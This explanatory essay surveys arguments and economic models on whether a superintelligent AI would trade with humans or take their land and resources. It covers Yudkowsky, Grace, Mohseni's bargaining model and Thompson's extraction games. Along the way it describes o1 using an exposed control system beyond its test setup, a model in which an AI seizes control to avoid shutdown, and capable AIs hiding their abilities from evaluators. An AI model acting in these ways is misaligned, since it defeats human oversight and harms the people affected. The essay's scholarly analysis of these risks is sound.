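Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote their paper partly to answer people who expected powerful machines to be peaceful. Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to benefit from trade and comparative advantage. The AI researcher Mark Waser thought that intelligent systems would have to become ethical because cooperation is useful for nearly any goal. The physicist Frank Tipler expected machines to leave humanity alone because resources are plentiful.

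In the model, one agent acts in a universe made up of separate regions. It has a stock of resources, which could include energy, matter or technology. At each step it divides them among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there. Its actions change the state of the region and may use up resources or produce more. The agent values the final state of each region separately, and its total score is

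*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

where *s*₁ is the final state of region 1, and so on. It chooses the plan with the highest total. Humans live in one of the regions, and the agent is indifferent to that region if its score there is the same whatever happens.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces something extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to the human region will take resources from it if the region offers a cheap lunch and the resources let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. The result also covers an agent that cares a little about the human region. If the best and worst things that could happen there differ in value by Δ*u*, the agent still takes the resources when they would raise its score elsewhere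 by more than Δ*u*, so slight concern for people protects them only if their resources are worth just as little to the agent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe whose regions consist of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which turns the cell into a permanent X, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose it cares about one region of ten 0s and is indifferent to a human region of ten cells. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn five of its own cells to change the other five, so it ends with five 1s. If it burns all the human cells, it ends with ten. Even an agent that likes 1s in the human region will turn nearly every cell there into a 1 or burn it, so people who wanted some other pattern would still lose it.

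The agent in this model will trade with people as long as that brings in more resources than anything else it could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought it reasonable to assume that trade would be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only if the agent was not much more powerful than all of humanity together.

Their proof is sound but depends heavily on the cheap lunch. If people could make an attack use more resources than it gained, there would be no cheap lunch and the theorem would not apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found this implausible because the Earth is so rich in energy. Besides the sunlight, an average square metre of land holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living things, and humans have long drawn a surplus from it. These figures leave out the resources needed to take that energy from people who fight back.

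The model also has only one planning agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that it can include others only by assuming that the agent can somehow predict the results of its actions in regions where others live. A group of machines that protect each other's property, as in Hanson's argument, would need a different model.

### Sparing the Earth some sunlight

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answered Tipler. A machine could take energy from both space and the Earth, so the fact that space has more doesn't show that the machine would leave the Earth alone. That would require evidence that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yielded.

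Yudkowsky put figures to this in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published first on Twitter and then by MIRI. He was answering people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and who expect superintelligences to ignore the Earth because the solar system is so large. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy, because the Earth covers that fraction of the sky as seen from the Sun. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, even though he would hardly notice the loss.

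People might offer to buy the sunlight. Yudkowsky compared this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he would pay that much only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepted Ricardo's theorem but objected that it assumes the workers on both sides go on existing. The theorem doesn't imply that European settlers would have become richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more to the settlers than the work of the people living on it. Similarly, for a superintelligence to gain more by trading with people on Earth than by taking their sunlight, they would have to use that sunlight to produce more of what it values than it could produce itself.

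People would find this price very hard to pay by working. The sunlight that reaches the Earth comes to about 22 megawatts per person, so people could pay for all of it only if a machine needed at least 22 megawatts to do the work of one human. Yudkowsky pointed out that 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of that sunlight, would be enough for everyone's bodies. A machine that cared about people could easily spare that much, even if it had only the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He concluded that people's survival depends on whether the machines care about them, and that the size of the solar system makes very little difference.

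However, gaining 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output is also a weak reason to destroy the Earth. If doing so carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything else, a machine that weighed average gains and losses would leave the gap for Earth's sunlight. So would a machine with a very slight liking for people. Yudkowsky's argument holds for a machine that already controls the Sun's output only if the machine has no reason at all to spare the Earth.

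The machine would have a stronger reason to take from people earlier on, before it has built anything in space, because nearly all the land and energy within its reach would be on Earth. Its expansion into space could also be dangerous, because most of the resources nearby are in the Sun, which people need to survive. *On Eating the Sun*, a post from January 2025, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the nearest other star is 4.25 light-years away.

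### Why people do not trade with ants

Sceptics often say that a superintelligence would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, keeping pests off crops or looking for leaks inside walls. A colony of a million ants can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, so it could probably clear up the 50 grams or so of crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. The colony eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that it might want $5, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

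People could not get most of these services by force. Killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs. In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what to do or promise them a reward, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. Even a simple agreement would help both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. AIs can talk to people, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply to trade between AIs and people.

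Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything people can. People might then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. But she sees no reason why this must happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, and thinks people might remain useful for some specialised tasks for a while.

Her argument is convincing about services, but the sceptics' calculation is about land. A builder who destroys an anthill usually wants the site, and would want it just as much if the ants were excellent cleaners. If the ants could talk, the builder might pay them to move, which could be cheaper than destroying the anthill and much better for the ants. Machines could make people the same offer if people had somewhere else to live.

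Communication also makes threats possible. A superintelligence could threaten a person into cleaning a floor, which nobody can do to an ant. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that a superintelligence need not pay people if it can force them to produce what it wants. Forced workers might do the job badly, much as a farmer who expects thieves puts less effort into the field, but this would be less of a problem for a superintelligence that could watch them closely.

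### Whether wanting resources means wanting all of them

The sceptics' argument is weaker if a machine needs only limited resources to achieve its goal. A chess robot whose goal was to win a thousand games and then stop would need little energy, and buying that energy might be less trouble than fighting for it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* accepts that some specific goals would limit an AI's growth.

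In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky argued that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want machines that can cure cancer, and he thought that training an AI on harder and harder problems would also make it more tenacious. His example was o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, the computer that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the secret o1 was looking for.

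The incident is good evidence that training can produce persistence. But o1 persisted at a task with a definite end, and a machine can work very hard toward a limited goal without trying to take all of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a lazy AI would stay harmless. It might build a tireless AI to do its work, because that could take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had the same worry about the economist Herbert Simon's 1956 suggestion to design agents that accept any plan that is good enough. Such an agent might accept a plan to build a powerful helper without that restraint. So a limited goal doesn't by itself guarantee limited behaviour. A designer would also have to make the AI avoid plans with large side effects, and researchers had only begun to study how to do that.

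Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the reasoning. He accepts that power helps with many goals, but doubts that AIs would therefore seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could also be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it valued green tea slightly too highly. To show that AIs would disempower humanity, the sceptics have to show that they would care far too little about the harm or want something else enough to outweigh it.

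Thorstad also thinks that modern AIs are unlikely to misunderstand their instructions disastrously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cures for cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a more powerful AI would do, since an AI can know what people value without sharing those values.

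Even if Thorstad is right, his argument does little to support the case for trade. He refrains from robbing the bank because of his values, but the defenders of trade promised peace with machines that gave human welfare no weight, and such machines would have none of his reasons not to steal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the sceptics' claim. He criticises proofs like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's for relying on detailed assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings, such as a world divided into regions. He assumes only that an agent faces a series of choices and chance events and picks the plan with the best expected result. He then asks what such an agent would do if its goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

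Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. But the idea often predicts little, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. A choice that leaves open everything another does, and more, is at least as good for any goal. But often each choice opens some possibilities and closes others. An AI that drove people off their land would gain energy but lose whatever only those people could do for it, and nobody could tell whether it would prefer the energy or their help without knowing its goals.

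Tarsney finds the prediction more reliable for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI that controlled everything could have both the land and the people's work. It could keep the people who were useful to it, on whatever terms it liked, and use the rest of the land for something else.

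## The objection that humans would lose bargaining power without violence

An AI strong enough to take people's land might get it without a fight. People who expect to lose have good reason to accept poor terms, and if they do, nobody has broken a law or wasted resources on a war. Defenders of trade are right that people accept a deal only when it leaves them better off than refusing would, but refusing may leave them much worse off than they were before the AI existed.

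A party's disagreement point is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. Suppose a town produced 100 a year before an AI arrived. The AI can outbid the town for land and energy, so without a deal the town would now produce only 50 and the AI 600. Together they could produce 1,000. A deal therefore adds 350, and both sides can accept any split that gives the town more than 50 and the AI more than 600. In the standard theory, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, the parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. Equal bargainers would halve the 350, and the town would get 225. If the AI bargained hard enough to keep nine tenths of the gain, the town would get 85, which it would be right to accept even though it would be 15% poorer than before the AI arrived.

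If the AI learned to produce 920 on its own, a deal would add only 30. The town could then get at most 80, however well it bargained.

Mohseni built his model to find out when this happens to humanity as a whole. He compares the agreed outcome with human welfare before AI, because people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI expect it to make them better off. He does not claim this baseline is the right moral standard, and a fair division might give people much more.

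### Two sources of leverage

In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and their welfare is

*u* = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, *s* is 1 and humans have everything, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans reach the same welfare with a fifth of them. Call the share they need *h*, here 0.2.

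The AI's capability, *κ*, is what it could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation. If it gives people a share *x* that is enough to maintain the work and infrastructure it relies on, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). Without people, it produces a fraction *θ* of what it could with their cooperation. This fraction ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing alone, to 1, where it produces just as much without people.

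An AI that gives human welfare no weight pays people only to keep its own output up. It gets *κ*(1 − *x*) by paying them and *κθ* by going it alone, so it will never pay a share above 1 − *θ*. Exchange can therefore keep humans above their old standard only while

*θ* < 1 − *h*

With *h* at 0.2, the limit is 0.8, so once the AI can produce 80% of its output without people, no price it would accept would restore what they had.

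Capability drops out of the condition because it multiplies the payoffs of both of the AI's options. A vastly capable AI that would lose a third of its output without people has as much reason to pay them a given share as a weak AI that would lose the same fraction. Comparative advantage ensures only that people add something, so in this model *θ* is below 1. If they add 5% to the AI's output, it will pay them at most 5% of the resources, a quarter of what they need.

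People have another source of leverage if they can make a breakdown expensive for the AI. Let *γ* be the output they could cost it, as a fraction of everything it could produce. A deal that keeps humans above their old standard is then possible only if

*h* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

An AI that needs nobody will leave people their 20% only if they could destroy more than 20% of what it can produce. Being able to destroy 30 units of output would be enough against an AI that can produce 100, but not against one that can produce 1,000, which would lose only 3%. Such an AI would also be better off without humans, so it would have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

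Even when the condition holds, people may not get a good deal. An AI could depend on them completely and still have nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or can commit itself first. If a breakdown would leave people with half their former welfare, the AI only has to offer them that much. In the example, it can do this with 7.6% of the resources, provided that this keeps people working.

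Mohseni traces one path along which an AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Humans on this path need a third of the resources, so exchange could in principle support them until the AI can produce two thirds of its output alone. But they fall below their old standard when it can produce only about one third. He chose the path for illustration, so the timing means little, but people can evidently start losing long before the AI stops needing them. He also tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. The condition for a good deal held in 62% of them, but exchange led to such a deal in only 37%.

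Several AIs competing for human help would bid up its price. But none would bid above 1 − *θ*, so if each could produce 90% of its output alone, people would get at most half of what they need. AIs that are copies of one model might bargain as one party, and then there would be no bidding.

### How much the AI would have to care

When the AI neither needs nor fears people, they can keep their old standard only if it gives their welfare some weight. Mohseni gives that weight the symbol *α* and assumes that the AI maximises

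(1 − *α*) × its own output + *α* × human welfare

Leaving humans a fifth of the resources costs the AI 0.2*κ* in output and adds 0.63 to human welfare. The AI prefers this to taking everything only if

*α* > 0.2*κ* / (0.2*κ* + 0.63)

The minimum weight is about 0.76 at a capability of 10 and 0.97 at 100. This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the weight must be higher, about 0.84 and 0.98 respectively.

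These figures depend on the units. If people measured human welfare in units a tenth of the size, every welfare figure would be ten times larger and the minimum weight at a capability of 10 would drop from 0.76 to 0.24, even though the AI hadn't changed. But in any fixed units, the minimum weight approaches 1 as capability grows, as long as the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if the value of more resources to the AI grows without limit compared with their value to humans.

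The results depend heavily on that assumption. In his trials, 42% of the combinations required a weight between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, while none required a weight as high as 0.9 when it did not. Where the AI was highly independent, bargained hard and could do people great damage, the median required weight was 0.98 if the value of its output grew with capability and 0.51 if it did not. The model therefore gives good reason to want AIs with limited goals, but it doesn't show whether engineers will build them.

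Training might also make an AI care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If half of its concern responds to real welfare and the other half to things that people's share doesn't affect, a nominal weight of 0.97 works like a weight of 0.94, which is too low for a capability of 100.

If there are many AIs, the generous ones have to survive competition from the rest. Julian Assange predicted in 1999 that a few greedy superintelligences would be enough to crowd out the others, and Mohseni works out when that would happen. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and those that care about humans give them 20% while the others give nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 30% of what each of these owns, a selfish AI loses 15% on average but saves 20%, so selfishness spreads. Confiscating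 80% would raise the average loss to 40% and stop the spread. But if the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, they become less vigilant as more of them are selfish, and in this example selfishness still spreads once more than half of the AIs are selfish. Developers who retire badly behaved models also count as monitors. As long as developers decide which AIs to copy, the process is closer to breeding animals than to natural selection.

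### Cheap to support, or not worth disturbing

An optimist can reply that growth will shrink the share of resources needed to support humans. If AI makes resources 50 times as productive in human hands, people need only 2% of those resources, and exchange can support people until the AI produces 98% of its output alone. The weight that the AI must give to human welfare also stops rising if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability. An AI with all the bargaining power must give human welfare a weight of 0.84 when capability is 100 and productivity is 50, the same weight as when they are 10 and 5.

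Mohseni accepts all this, and it is a serious reply if the AI cares about people even moderately. It doesn't help if the AI doesn't care about them, because anything it leaves to people reduces its own output, however rich everyone has become. He also doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, since people will always require some land, food and energy.

Barnett replies that an AI with no use for humans also has little reason to harm them. This concerns the disagreement point, because if the AI could get all it wanted without touching anything the town used, the town would still produce its 100 when talks failed. Trade would end, but nobody would be poorer than before AI. Mohseni agrees, but notes that an AI can lower people's disagreement point without attacking them, by paying more than they can for land and power.

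Barnett's reply also leaves out people's wish to stay in charge. In an extension of the model, people value being able to correct the AI as well as what they consume. An AI with all the bargaining power then has to give their welfare a weight of at least

*ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

where *ρ* is the chance that people would use full control to correct it, *g* is the value it places on what it would lose, and *c* is how much people value control. With *g* at 1 and the other two at 0.5, the minimum is 0.5. If people would correct it only a quarter of the time, the minimum falls to a third. Effective oversight thus demands more goodwill from the AI than feeble oversight does.

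### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

People might avoid these outcomes by settling terms now, while AI still needs people. But a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Political scientists who study the causes of war call this a commitment problem.

Suppose people now get 60 out of a joint output of 100, and the AI gets 40. If people let the AI improve, joint output will reach 1,000, and both would be better off if people got 100 and the AI got 900. The AI would be willing to promise this split, but once improved it could limit people to 25, and they would have no way to hold it to the promise. They foresee this and stop its development, so both keep their current shares.

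Mohseni's version has two periods, and humans can halt development after the first. In his worked example, the AI becomes fifty times as capable, and the damage a breakdown would do to people rises from 20% to 80% of their former welfare. He varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power. When the AI gave human welfare no weight, people halted development at a loss to both sides in 65% of the cases. A weight of 0.8 raised the figure to 86%, because the AI gave people such good terms in the first period that they had more to lose by going on. These halts disappeared only once the weight passed about 0.995. Making AIs somewhat kinder could therefore make people more reluctant to let them advance, at least if people understand how fragile the kindness is.

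A binding commitment would solve the problem, but it would have to hold even if the AI could later outthink whoever enforces it. People would also have to negotiate its terms, and they will get better ones if they do so while the AI still depends on them.

People also need to know when to halt an AI's development. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then a capable AI gains by appearing less capable, whatever its intentions. If evaluators detect the pretence half the time, the AI will pretend whenever the disadvantage of doing so is less than half the benefit of continued development. If highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them hide their ability, and evaluators learn nothing from an unimpressive result. Researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. Mohseni concludes that people should not base the decision to halt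 on capability alone.

### Which humans keep their leverage

In the argument so far, humanity has bargained as one party, but most people would have to bargain against each other. Suppose an AI cannot work without a certain kind of engineer, and ten towns can each supply them. A town without the contract would produce 50. If one town asks for 90, another can win the work by asking for 80, and the bidding continues until the winner gets barely more than 50. No town gets back to 100, even though the AI would produce nothing without engineers. The towns could get back to 100 by forming a cartel and keeping it together.

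A group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere is in a much better position. In a case Mohseni computed, 5% of the population controls computing and its supply chain. This elite stays above its old standard without goodwill from the AI until the AI can produce 92% of its output alone. To stay above theirs, the rest need the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when it can produce 50% of its output alone, and 0.96 when it can produce 90%. The gap comes from his assumptions that ordinary people bargain from a weaker position and have more to lose if bargaining breaks down. When he gave them the elite's figures for both, they needed no goodwill at 50%.

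If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the same mathematics applies to ordinary people and the owners of AI, with *α* measuring how much the owners care about everyone else.

### Governments and markets that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI seeks power. People influence economies and states partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour, so most economic activity consists of people making things for other people. Past regimes have seized property and committed genocide, but they still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.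 AI that can do people's work would remove that limit.

A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Mohseni cites Michael Ross's research on oil and democracy to support a similar point, that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. The research is useful evidence because it concerns existing governments, though even an oil state needs people to staff its army and offices.

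Much of the change would come from ordinary competition. A firm that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets machines decide. Students will avoid years of training for work that machines may soon do, so human workers will become scarcer and less skilled, which gives firms another reason to automate. A government could step in, but firms that profit from automation would have growing resources to lobby it.

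Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are rich, perhaps from dividends or a basic income, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Hanson foresaw roughly the relative kind and was content with it. It would also pass Mohseni's test if people cared only about consumption. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer decide how to use its wealth. They also doubt that people without influence could prevent absolute disempowerment from following.

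The game theorist Roger Myerson similarly argues that if AI does office work cheaply, organisations can grow larger while fewer people direct them. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, divides workers into "caretakers", who had to turn up in person during the covid-19 pandemic, and "networkers", who could work from home. Networkers receive text and data, apply knowledge to them and send out more text and data, which developers can train AI to do. Motors and electricity, by contrast, increased the demand for office workers, because motors replaced muscle while fast communication made human brains more useful to large organisations. Myerson thinks that the educated middle class this created may have helped democracy to spread.

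Myerson does not think this is inevitable. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education and strengthening the local foundations of political institutions, measures that voters could adopt while governments still depend on them.

Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a bleak scenario and a hopeful one. In the hopeful one, cheap AI could help citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Votes would then be better informed, but this would help citizens less if their government no longer needed their votes, taxes or labour, which is the change that worries Myerson. The hopeful scenario therefore depends on democratic institutions surviving that change.

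### Whether owners would keep their property

People who expect to lose their jobs to AI might try to buy shares in it first. Many people online call the alternative joining a "permanent underclass". *Escape the Permanent Underclass* explains that it would be permanent because workers cannot win concessions by striking when a machine will do their work instead. It quotes a prediction by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that, without a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when AI replaces labour, or to their heirs.

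Two essays that circulated in June 2026 replied that the rich would not be safe either. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes an economy in which AIs do all the work, the state enforces property rights, and neither needs the small group of shareholders who own the factories. In a war for survival, the state wants those factories. The owners object and sue, but they have no army and produce nothing, and their wealth consists of legal titles that the state can cancel. After the state takes the factories, the AIs keep building missiles there without interruption.

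States that respect property have usually done better than those that seize it. According to the essay, this is because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds, and that reason doesn't apply to an obedient AI, which works just as hard whoever owns it. If the farmer in Besley and Ghatak's model were a machine that didn't mind theft, the thief would get the full crop every year. If the AIs are obedient, this is a strong argument against relying on economic incentives to protect owners. AIs that wanted property of their own might take a seizure as a warning, as Hanson hoped they would.

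The other essay, *against the permanent underclass*, compares today's investors with the senators of ancient Rome. Senators used slave labour to outcompete small farmers and buy their land, and later emperors tied many landless workers to the estates by law. Yet by the eighth century the senators had disappeared as a ruling class across the former western empire. They had left the fighting to soldiers, and power passed to the soldiers' commanders. The essay expects AI to take the soldiers' role. It adds that being rich can be dangerous when a new ruler is insecure, as it was when the dictator Sulla had rich opponents killed and seized their estates.

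The comparison is better evidence about classes than about individuals. Senators stayed rich for centuries after they began to lose power, and in Gaul many of their families joined the new military and church elite. An investor today could reasonably hope for a few comfortable decades, although AI may shorten every stage of the decline.

The essays and their opponents disagree mainly about how much political power money buys. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, leans towards the essays' view that governments are stronger than companies. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, he estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The total is lower for routes involving only the leader of an AI company, at about 8%, mainly because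 the company's own government could see the threat and stop it. He says the figures are largely gut estimates.

Mohseni's elite kept its leverage because it controlled something the AI needed. A shareholder has that kind of control only if a court will enforce it, but an official who can cut off a data centre's power doesn't need a court. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* predicts that officials will lose their hold as well. People need sleep and take hours over decisions that an AI makes in seconds, so a state at war gains by handing more decisions to machines, until its leaders only choose from options the machines have prepared. This prediction depends on rival states being unable to agree to keep people in command. If they could make such an agreement and verify that everyone was keeping it, no government would have to give up control to survive.

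## When a stronger party would choose restraint

Rulers have often been strong enough to take everything their subjects owned, and economists have studied why many of them took less. Thompson applied their explanations to a superhuman AI that gives human welfare no weight. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed Thompson's paper as a contribution to a new literature but did not treat it as conclusive.

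The paper, revised in June 2026, describes four games in which an AI wants zinc that people own. The AI can be punished only in the first game, and in two of the games it never pays for anything.

### Theft that people would punish

In the opening game the AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. They might fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or keep a bond it had posted for good behaviour. The punishment is severe enough that the AI would rather have bought the zinc. But people also lose something by punishing, so the AI expects them to do it only if letting the theft pass would be worse for them. If people would lose 100 by letting a theft pass but only 60 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, the AI buys. If they would lose 150 by punishing it, the AI steals.

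An AI can therefore get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing. Thompson accepts this and compares it to the crime that every society tolerates. Many small thefts could still add up to a large one. People might prevent that by becoming known for punishing theft even when they lose more by it than they lost to the theft, but in a game with one round they would have no reason to build such a reputation.

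### People who can leave

The next game has several AIs, each dominant in its own area and too strong for people to punish. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. A patient AI avoids this by "skimming", or taking little enough that people stay.

Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". The AI doesn't trade, because he assumes it always gains less from buying zinc than from robbing whoever is left after the others have fled. Competition between AIs lowers the amount they steal, but people still lose something in every period and get nothing in return.

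The miners also need a better place to go. Thompson suggests that a rival AI might take less from them because it needs less zinc, is kinder or is better at stealing. If every AI plundered newcomers, nobody would gain by leaving. Leaving also means giving up the mine, though miners can take their skills and tools with them.

### A ruler that taxes

People may be unable to escape, perhaps because the AIs collude or one of them is far stronger than the rest. Thompson argues, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, that a single dominant AI would still show restraint. The AI can take whatever people produce in future, so it would lose by ruining them. It can tax them instead, leaving them enough each period that they keep working. Again, it never trades, because taxes bring in more than buying would.

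Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it then gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets in each period by taxing. With a discount factor of *δ*, taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) and plundering is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI taxes if

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose plunder yields 100 now but only 5 a period afterwards, because people who expect to lose everything make very little. Taxing yields 30 a period. An AI that taxes gives up 70 now and gains 25 in every later period, so it taxes if its discount factor is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

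The tax may be heavy. In Besley and Ghatak's model of the farmer who fears theft, a ruler who wanted to collect as much as possible would take half the crop. The farmer would then work less, the expected harvest would halve, and after allowing for his effort he would have a quarter of what he would have had without the tax. Thompson writes that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient owner would give people food, health care and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time.

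He also suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more and the AI would collect more. But people would invest more only if they believed the AI could not later break the commitment, and it is hard to see what would stop an AI that nobody can punish.

### Whether patience makes an AI safer

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it doesn't age and can survive as a backup copy. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term may make things worse, since a short-sighted AI that gained power would plunder.

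Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, found that patience instead gives an AI more reason to seize control while people can still switch it off. In his model the AI earns the same reward every period until people shut it down. It can remove that risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but carries a one-off penalty and takes up a period in which the AI earns nothing. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% a period. For a patient AI with a discount factor of 0.99, staying under human control is worth about 50 periods' reward and taking over is worth 99 before the penalty, so it takes over unless the penalty is nearly 49 periods' reward or more. A less patient AI with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves people in control even if there is no penalty.

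A patient AI therefore has more reason to take power, but also more reason to use it mildly. Designers who expect people to keep control of the off switch have good reason to prefer a short-sighted AI, but Thompson's warning applies if people lose that control.

### Replacing the people

In the taxing game, Thompson assumes that the AI's income after plundering falls below what it would have collected in tax. This is reasonable if only people can produce the zinc. But suppose the AI can use machines to work the land and ore that people were using. Plunder then yields 100 at once and 60 a period from the machines afterwards, while taxing still yields 30 a period. The AI would prefer taxing only if its discount factor were above 70/40, or 1.75. A discount factor can't be above 1, so the AI would choose plunder however patient it was.

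People's position gets worse well before machines reach that level:

| What the AI gets in each period after plunder | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | none |

The example assumes that the machines are free. If building them cost 200, an AI with a discount factor below 0.74 would plunder without building them. Between 0.74 and about 0.81, it would tax. Above that, it would plunder and build, because it would be patient enough to spend 200 now for 60 in each later period. Only the most patient AIs, which Thompson expects to be the mildest rulers, would therefore replace people.

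He concludes that the worst outcome happens only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But once machines can do the work well enough, that outcome can happen even if the AI is patient.

Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote, using comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at producing zinc, its thinking may be worth more in interstellar engineering or the design of tiny machines. It would then gain more by letting people produce the zinc and taxing them. This argument is good if the AI has to take its machines away from other work. Suppose machines that could bring in 60 a period from mining would otherwise earn 40 from engineering. Moving them to the mines adds only 20, less than the tax of 30, and an AI with a discount factor of at least 0.875 keeps the people.

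But the AI could build more machines instead of moving the ones it has. Mining zinc probably doesn't take a superhuman mind, so a miner would compete with the cheapest machine that can do the job. Comparative advantage also doesn't show that supporting people is the best use of the land and energy they need, as Yudkowsky objected in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The footnote supports the assumption only if machines stay so scarce that none can be spared for the mine.

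The replacement example works only if the machines need the resources people are using. If the machines could bring in the same 60 from ore that nobody was mining, the AI could run them there and keep taxing people.

Mohseni finds a similar pattern in biology. Very unequal partners stay together either because the stronger still needs the weaker or because it controls the weaker's reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. When the need ends, the weaker partner can disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do a job it had needed them for. People taxed by an AI, as in Thompson's scenario, would be in the position of livestock, which those who hope for a partnership with AI want to avoid.

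### Payment before the goods exist

In the last of Thompson's games, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to hold back in order to tax people later. People move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need for themselves, the AI would do better to ignore them than to steal so little. But the AI still wants zinc, and it can get some only by paying people in advance to make it.

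Whether the AI pays people in advance for zinc depends on how it values the delay before delivery. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people to do something else would be worth 40. The AI pays if its discount factor over the waiting time is at least 0.8. Otherwise it leaves people alone with a bare living. If people take the payment and make nothing, the AI seizes what little they have, so they do better to deliver.

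People don't need to organise to hold back production, because each of them would lose any surplus they produced. By Thompson's own ranking of the payoffs, people get the full benefit of a sale from an AI that pays in advance, but never from the AI that taxes them. He nevertheless presents the game as the bleakest of the four for people.

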